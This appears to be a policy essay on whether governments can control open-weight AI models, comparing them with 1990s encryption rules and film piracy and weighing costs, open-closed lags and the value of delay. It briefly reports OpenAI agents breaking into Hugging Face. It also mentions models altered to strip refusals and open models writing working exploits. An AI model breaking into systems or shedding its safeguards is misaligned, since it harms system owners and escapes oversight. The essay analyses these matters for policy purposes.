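Foreign supply undermines American controls on open weights more than it undermined the encryption rules, because Chinese companies already fill the kind of gap in supply that foreign encryption makers left open. Xinhua, citing Hugging Face, reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the platform's downloads over the previous year. Graylin and Rosenwasser put them at roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

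Both figures probably overstate how much people depend on Chinese models. One user or automated system can download a model many times, and OpenRouter attracts programmers who shop around on price. Both figures also leave out most people who use a closed chatbot directly. Still, it is clear from them that a user who lost access to an American open model could easily find a good replacement.

If Washington banned American developers from publishing a model no better than K3, almost everyone could therefore still get a model at least as capable. The ban would still hurt hospitals and businesses that wanted to run an American model themselves, because they would have to choose a foreign one. Webster observes that American companies keep even their older models closed, so the immediate effect on supply might be small and would fall mainly on the minority of companies that do publish.

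A national control could gain time, however, if a model can do something no foreign open model can. That might perhaps be enough time for software companies to fix the flaws that the model could find. Overall rankings are a poor guide to how much time a control would gain. K3 came third in general ability, but the American and British assessment suggests that Chinese models lagged further behind in cyberattacks. Officials would need to measure the gap in the particular ability that worried them before imposing a control, and keep measuring it afterwards, because the control would lose its purpose once a foreign developer published an equivalent model.

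The 2025 rule had the right structure because it released closed models from control once an open model had overtaken them. But it compared models by overall power, and a better version would base release on whether a public model already had the specific dangerous ability.

### Joint restraint by the United States and China

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would change this calculation considerably. Hoffman and colleagues found encryption makers in 35 countries, far too many for Wassenaar to manage, but developers in the United States and China produce most of the strongest AI models, and some apparent alternatives depend on theirs. Singapore's national model, the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and the Rio model all build on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing new versions, those projects could keep the old ones but would have to find another source of improvements.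 Independent developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, would still need to join the agreement or accept similar limits.

The two governments could also detect a breach easily. Unlike a missile, published weights can't be hidden, because people have to be able to download them. Secret transfers to a favoured customer would be harder to find, so an agreement would work better against open release than against deals between governments.

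Joint restraint would affect only future models. K3 and earlier models would remain in circulation, and people would keep fine-tuning them. Both governments would also have to agree on which models to hold back before either developer published, so they would need to share some test methods and trust each other's results. China already has experience with review before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that companies there must pass a security assessment before offering an AI service to the public, and that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. But political content is a large part of those reviews, and Washington would not accept it as a reason to block a model.

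Beijing also gains from open release. An article in Lawfare compares China's open models to the subsidised telecommunications equipment it once sold to poorer countries. Both let other countries adopt a technology cheaply but leave them reliant on Chinese companies to support it. Beijing would lose that advantage under a general ban on open weights, so it is more likely to accept an agreement limited to a few abilities.

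Cyberattacks are the most obvious area where the United States and China might agree on controls. The US government acted against Anthropic's models over their cyber safeguards, and the Chinese draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The Chinese ministry says it wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. Caixin reported in late September that the two countries had agreed, as part of a trade deal, to set up an AI dialogue, where they could discuss the issue.

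They would first have to decide how such a ban applies to general-purpose models. A strong coding model can often find vulnerabilities and write malicious code even if its developer never intended it to. If the Chinese prohibition covers such a model, the company cannot publish it, but if it covers only specialised tools, the company could release the model under an automatic licence with its dangerous ability intact. The lawyers who had joined the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that they were still waiting to see whether clearer guidance would come.

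## How weights differ from encryption code and copied films

A joint limit on AI models is conceivable only because few organisations can train the strongest ones, whereas any competent programmer could write an encryption program. Weights also differ from encryption code and copied films in the hardware they need, how quickly better models replace them and the harm they might do. Compared with the 1990s, some of these differences make control easier and others make it harder.

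### The cost of making the first copy

Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely by himself, and DeCSS combined the work of three people. Training a leading AI model takes a wealthy company. The nonprofit Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. The training used about 246 million hours of computing on H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. In August 2026 Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment maker Cisco, put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *A Closed-Source AI Model Burns $5 Billion and May Be Outdated in Months*. Patel's figure is rough, but a large increase since Grok 4 is believable because Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year.

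The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, including the cost of serving customers.

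These costs make it easier for a government to prevent the first release of a frontier model, because it only has to watch a few companies, all of which have offices and investors and use a lot of electricity.

The best reply is that companies following the leaders spend much less on developing models. DeepSeek's V3 model reportedly cost $5.6 million to train (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Reports put Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million, but the company's chief executive said that this was not an official number and that research and experiments were a major part of the cost (Lv, 2025). Annual budgets are a better guide. Denain and Wu report that in about a year Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing and MiniMax spent $141 million, each less than a twentieth of OpenAI's total.

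A later Moonshot model gives an idea of the discount. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's general index of ability (148 against 150). Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a tenth of its more speculative figure for GPT-5. Denain and Wu's method turns operations into money. The chips they consider can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and training typically achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that speed. At 25 per cent:

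5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 6.5 million chip-hours

At $2.25 an hour, that comes to about $15 million. The total ranges from $7 million to $33 million, depending on the assumptions. Many companies could afford that, though they would also need a skilled team and a budget for failed experiments.

Companies following the leaders need less computing partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation may let a company match a model's broad abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. The reduction can be much larger for a single narrow skill. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 7 billion weights, the small model scored 93 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97, but only 49 per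 cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72.

This matters because someone planning an attack needs only a few skills rather than a good general model. It is an open question whether hacking or virology skills distil as well as competition mathematics. Small models tend to be worse at recalling facts, which would be a handicap in biology. Leading developers can also limit distillation by restricting their best models to internal use or selected customers.

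The number of possible producers will also grow. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of developers will grow more slowly, because one company can train several models. But a government that can watch every frontier developer now may not be able to watch every developer that reaches today's level in 2030.

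High training costs limit only who can develop and release the original model. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs, and once a developer publishes a model, others can build on it cheaply. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its own agent, and the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its Inkling model. Removing safeguards costs even less. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, found thousands of models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately altered to remove refusals.

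### The cost of running it

DeCSS ran on a teenager's home computer, but a large model needs far more memory than a home computer has, because its weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. At 4 bits per weight, the two-trillion-weight model from the printing example needs 1 terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the weights would need 13 of them. Servers usually have eight, so the user would need two servers, which would leave three chips for the text the model is working on.

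Denain and Wu assume a similar chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. Sixteen would cost $24 to $48 an hour, or roughly $17,000 to $35,000 a month. Newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so four would be just enough to hold the weights.

Kimi K3 is larger and needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory. The chip rental company Vast.ai says in *Kimi K3* that one server with eight B300s can run it. Thunder Compute, another rental company, says K3 needs several servers and cites Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more chips. That recommendation is for a company serving many customers at once. Someone working alone can accept slow answers, so they need little more than enough memory to hold the model.

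Most users of a large open model will reach it through a company that runs it for them and charges by the token, because few people will rent a server for everyday tasks. Fortune reports that Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Courts could order companies that host a model to stop, as they did with the sellers of DVD-copying software.

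A few determined people are much harder to stop this way, because they need little computing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured the cost in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). AISI gave models a budget of 100 million tokens to work through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although both models stalled partway. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a more practical test. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users.

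A rental company would have to notice a customer renting sixteen chips among all its others. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing equal to about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing belongs to or serves others besides the frontier labs. A rule that monitors only clusters large enough to train a frontier model would miss the sixteen-chip customer. Catching that customer would require checks on small customers in every country with chips for rent.

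Compression further reduces the hardware needed. At 2 bits per weight, the two-trillion-weight model would fit on seven H100s, with some loss of quality. Compressed versions of K3 still need several data-centre chips, according to Thunder Compute. Small models are a bigger threat to this kind of control in the long run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that pattern holds, people who can't run today's largest model at home will be able to run one about as good on most tests within a year or so.

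### How long a model stays ahead

Studios lose sales to pirated copies many years after a film's release because people still watch old films such as *The Matrix*, but newer AI models overtake older ones within months. The lag between closed and open models therefore gives an estimate of how long it would matter if a government blocked the publication of one frontier model.

Evaluators have measured the lag in several ways. Epoch AI compared models on its general index. AISI tested whether models could carry out hacking tasks, and Epoch AI later measured hacking ability with its own index. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), a blog post by researchers who run one of the benchmarks, used 17 tests. For each score, the researchers counted the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open model to do so. They separated public tests, whose questions a developer could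 train on, from private ones.

| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
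| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that open models do better on familiar questions than on new ones. According to the blog post, the lag on real work is probably longer still. But the private results may exaggerate the lag, because testers often ran the open models through outside companies whose faulty set-ups can make a model perform worse.

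The sources agree less on the trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since shrunk, while the blog post found that the general lag had grown since January 2025. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

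Forecasting the lag is harder than measuring it. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this estimate with Kimi K3, which was released ten weeks later and rivalled leading American models on key tests. Those tests did not mainly measure hacking, so K3's results do not prove Amodei wrong. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) concludes that K3 and GLM-5.3, unlike DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable.

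All these measurements also show only how long open models took to match closed ones in the past. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest recorded jumps, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warned that its results did not predict how soon open models would repeat them.

If the lag stays between about four and ten months, keeping a single frontier model private delays the public release of a similar one by at most that long. That is far shorter than the four years that encryption rules kept Netscape's strong browser from most foreign customers. But the control also doesn't have to last as long as a film studio's fight against copying, which goes on for decades, because most of the benefit of holding back a model comes in its first year. A control that covered every capable developer, including those in China, would last longer, because the measured lag depends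 on someone being free to publish.

The weakness in this argument is that a model keeps its abilities after it loses its lead. Weights that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after ten better models have appeared. Ordinary users find old models less attractive, though some are still satisfied with them. One programmer commenting on the blog post still sometimes chose a small open model over a leading closed one because it made him supervise the work closely. An old model becomes less useful for hacking as companies fix the flaws it can find. But people have no comparable way to fix their vulnerability to a new pathogen, so a published model with dangerous biological skills might remain a threat for many years.

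### Stopping most people and stopping everyone

Copyright owners gain a little from every person who gives up piracy, and American intelligence agencies gained from every message sent with weak encryption. Both could therefore benefit from a control even if it often failed. Preventing a rare catastrophe is harder, because the wrong person may need to evade the control only once to cause one.

Suppose that 20 groups want to use a banned model for a catastrophic attack, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting a copy. The chance that all 20 fail to get one is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one gets a copy is about 88 per cent. The table repeats this calculation for other levels of control.

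| Each group's chance of getting a copy | Average number that get one | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | More than 99.99% |
| 10% | 2 | 88% |
| 5% | 1 | 64% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 10% |

Cutting each group's chance of getting the file from 50 to 10 per cent would be a great success in anti-piracy enforcement, because it would stop four-fifths of those who would otherwise have had it. But it hardly changes the chance that at least one group gets a copy. To bring that chance down to 10 per cent, the control has to cut each group's chance to about 0.5 per cent.

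The 88 per cent figure assumes that the 20 groups succeed or fail independently. After a model is public, the groups search separately, though one that finds a copy can pass it on to others. Before publication, they all face the same barrier, the developer's security. If it holds, all 20 fail, so a 10 per cent chance of a leak means a 10 per cent chance that at least one group gets a copy, not 88 per cent. But if the weights leak publicly, all 20 may get them. This is a strong reason to focus on preventing first publication, because enforcement afterwards has to succeed against each group separately.

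The sum also leaves out what happens after a group gets a copy. An attacker still has to run the model, get useful help from it and carry out the plan, and could fail at any stage. Suppose a group that has the weights succeeds 5 per cent of the time. If each of the 20 groups has a 50 per cent chance of getting a copy, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 10 per cent. Under this assumption, a control that stops most of the groups prevents most of the risk, even though at least one group will probably get a copy.

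The value of partial control over weights therefore depends on how hard the remaining steps are for an attacker who gets a copy. Özcan and colleagues recommend making those steps harder, for example by having companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders more carefully. If that works, partial control becomes more valuable. But if a future model could guide an amateur through every step, a copy would be most of what an attacker needed, and partial control would achieve little.

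Mass misuse is much closer to piracy. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes how criminals have used WormGPT, a program built on the open model GPT-J, to write malicious software and convincing phishing emails. The harm from phishing grows roughly with the number of people doing it and the number of messages they send. A control that made half of them give up would prevent a good part of the harm, especially if those who did were unskilled and had no easy substitute. The harm would probably fall by less than half, though, because the most active criminals would be the last to stop.

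### Delay as a goal

A control that cannot stop an ability from spreading might still delay it. The National Research Council found that delay was one of the two main purposes of the encryption rules. For AI, the argument for delay depends on defenders acting before attackers do. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

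The benefit of waiting comes from the fixes defenders make before release, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a newly published model creates a 3 per cent chance of a serious attack each month until defenders have fixed the flaws it can find, which takes them six months. If the developer publishes at once, the chance of an attack during those six months is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17 per cent. If the developer waits six months while defenders use the model privately, that risk disappears. If it waits only four, two months of risk remain, with about a 6 per cent chance of an attack. If defenders do nothing during the wait, it only postpones the 17 per cent risk.

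Delay is therefore most useful against dangers that defenders can remove within months. Software flaws are a good example, but a fix protects only those who install it, and Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that an open model can work out an attack from the fix itself. Faster updates help browsers, which can install fixes automatically, much more than hospital equipment that nobody can switch off for maintenance.

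The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This supports a long delay, but it also means a delay of four to seven months will end before the slowest defenders are ready. Biological defences could take longer still. Better screening of DNA orders might be possible within a year or two if governments paid for it, but new vaccines and the factories to make them usually take longer.

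Defenders also need access to the model during the delay. A rule that kept a dangerous model from everyone would prevent attacks with that model for a while, but it would leave defenders no better prepared when the delay ended. The delay works best when a developer keeps its model closed but shares it with software companies, banks and hospitals before anyone publishes an equivalent. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos was a version of this. Developers still have to decide who counts as a defender, and small organisations without access would get fixes only when their suppliers sent them.

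### What the public gains from open weights

Opponents of the encryption rules turned out to be right about the value of strong encryption. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the cryptography the government once restricted now underpins online banking and shopping. It asks whether limits on open models would resemble those restrictions or the controls on nuclear exports.

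Besides privacy and customisation, open weights give users a model that its developer cannot change or take away. AISI uses open weights for some of its own safety research. Nobel and colleagues cite a study involving a Boston hospital in which Meta's Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases. Open models are also cheap. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the models people need for routine work can cost up to 50 times less than the most advanced ones.

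CSIS expects some of the same benefits for the American armed forces, which could run a model on their own machines, train it on classified data and hire a different contractor to maintain it. For comparison, the Army once turned down a helicopter bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder did not offer enough of the technical data other companies would need to service the aircraft.

Open weights can help with defence too. Cisco has released open models that search code for vulnerabilities. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems able to stop one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos considers this claim overstated and thinks the industry should not publish dangerous abilities at all.

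The comparison with encryption is weakest on this point. Encryption mainly protects its users. A criminal can hide behind it, which makes police work harder, but it doesn't help him read anyone else's messages. A model that finds flaws in software is equally useful for fixing them and for exploiting them. Who gains more depends on who acts faster, and Delangue and Papadatos disagree about that because they are thinking of different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can start using a new model during an attack, while most hospitals don't.

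Open weights also differ from encryption in having a substitute. In the 1990s, a bank that could not use strong encryption had no other way to protect its messages. Today a company can have a closed model check its code. The substitute is imperfect, since the developer may refuse legitimate security work, raise its prices or, as Anthropic briefly did, lose its permission to serve foreigners. Scientists who study how a model works also need the weights themselves to look inside it. Nobel and colleagues add that weights are only one component of an AI system, and someone checking whether a model learned from biased or illegal material needs the training data too.

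Nobody has added up these benefits and compared them with the risks. CSIS calls its own evidence preliminary and asks for estimates of the savings. The benefits could still be large. Any estimate of encryption's benefits made in 1996 would have been far too low, because most of the online commerce that now depends on encryption did not exist.

The comparison with encryption seems fair for most open models, which are useful to millions of people and add little to what an attacker can already do. It is much less convincing for a model that gives substantial help with a catastrophic attack. Most users could manage with a substitute, but safety researchers may need to study the dangerous model itself. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers could give the most sensitive weights only to verified users for approved purposes. That would let some of the research continue, though each laboratory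 that received a copy would be another place the weights could leak from.
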